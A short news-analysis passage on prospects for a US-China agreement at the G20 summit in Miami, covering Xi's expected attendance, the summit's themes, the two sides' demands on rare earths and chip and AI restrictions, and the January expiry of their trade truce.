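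### The G20 meeting in Miami

The next opportunity for an agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). By 5 December, neither government had announced the terms of any joint guardrails.

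Washington wants faster export licences for rare earths, while Beijing wants looser restrictions on chips and AI, according to Стандарт's *Преди срещата на Г-20! Кой отива при Тръмп*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January. China also has reason to seek concessions before the new Congress takes office that month, because Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls.
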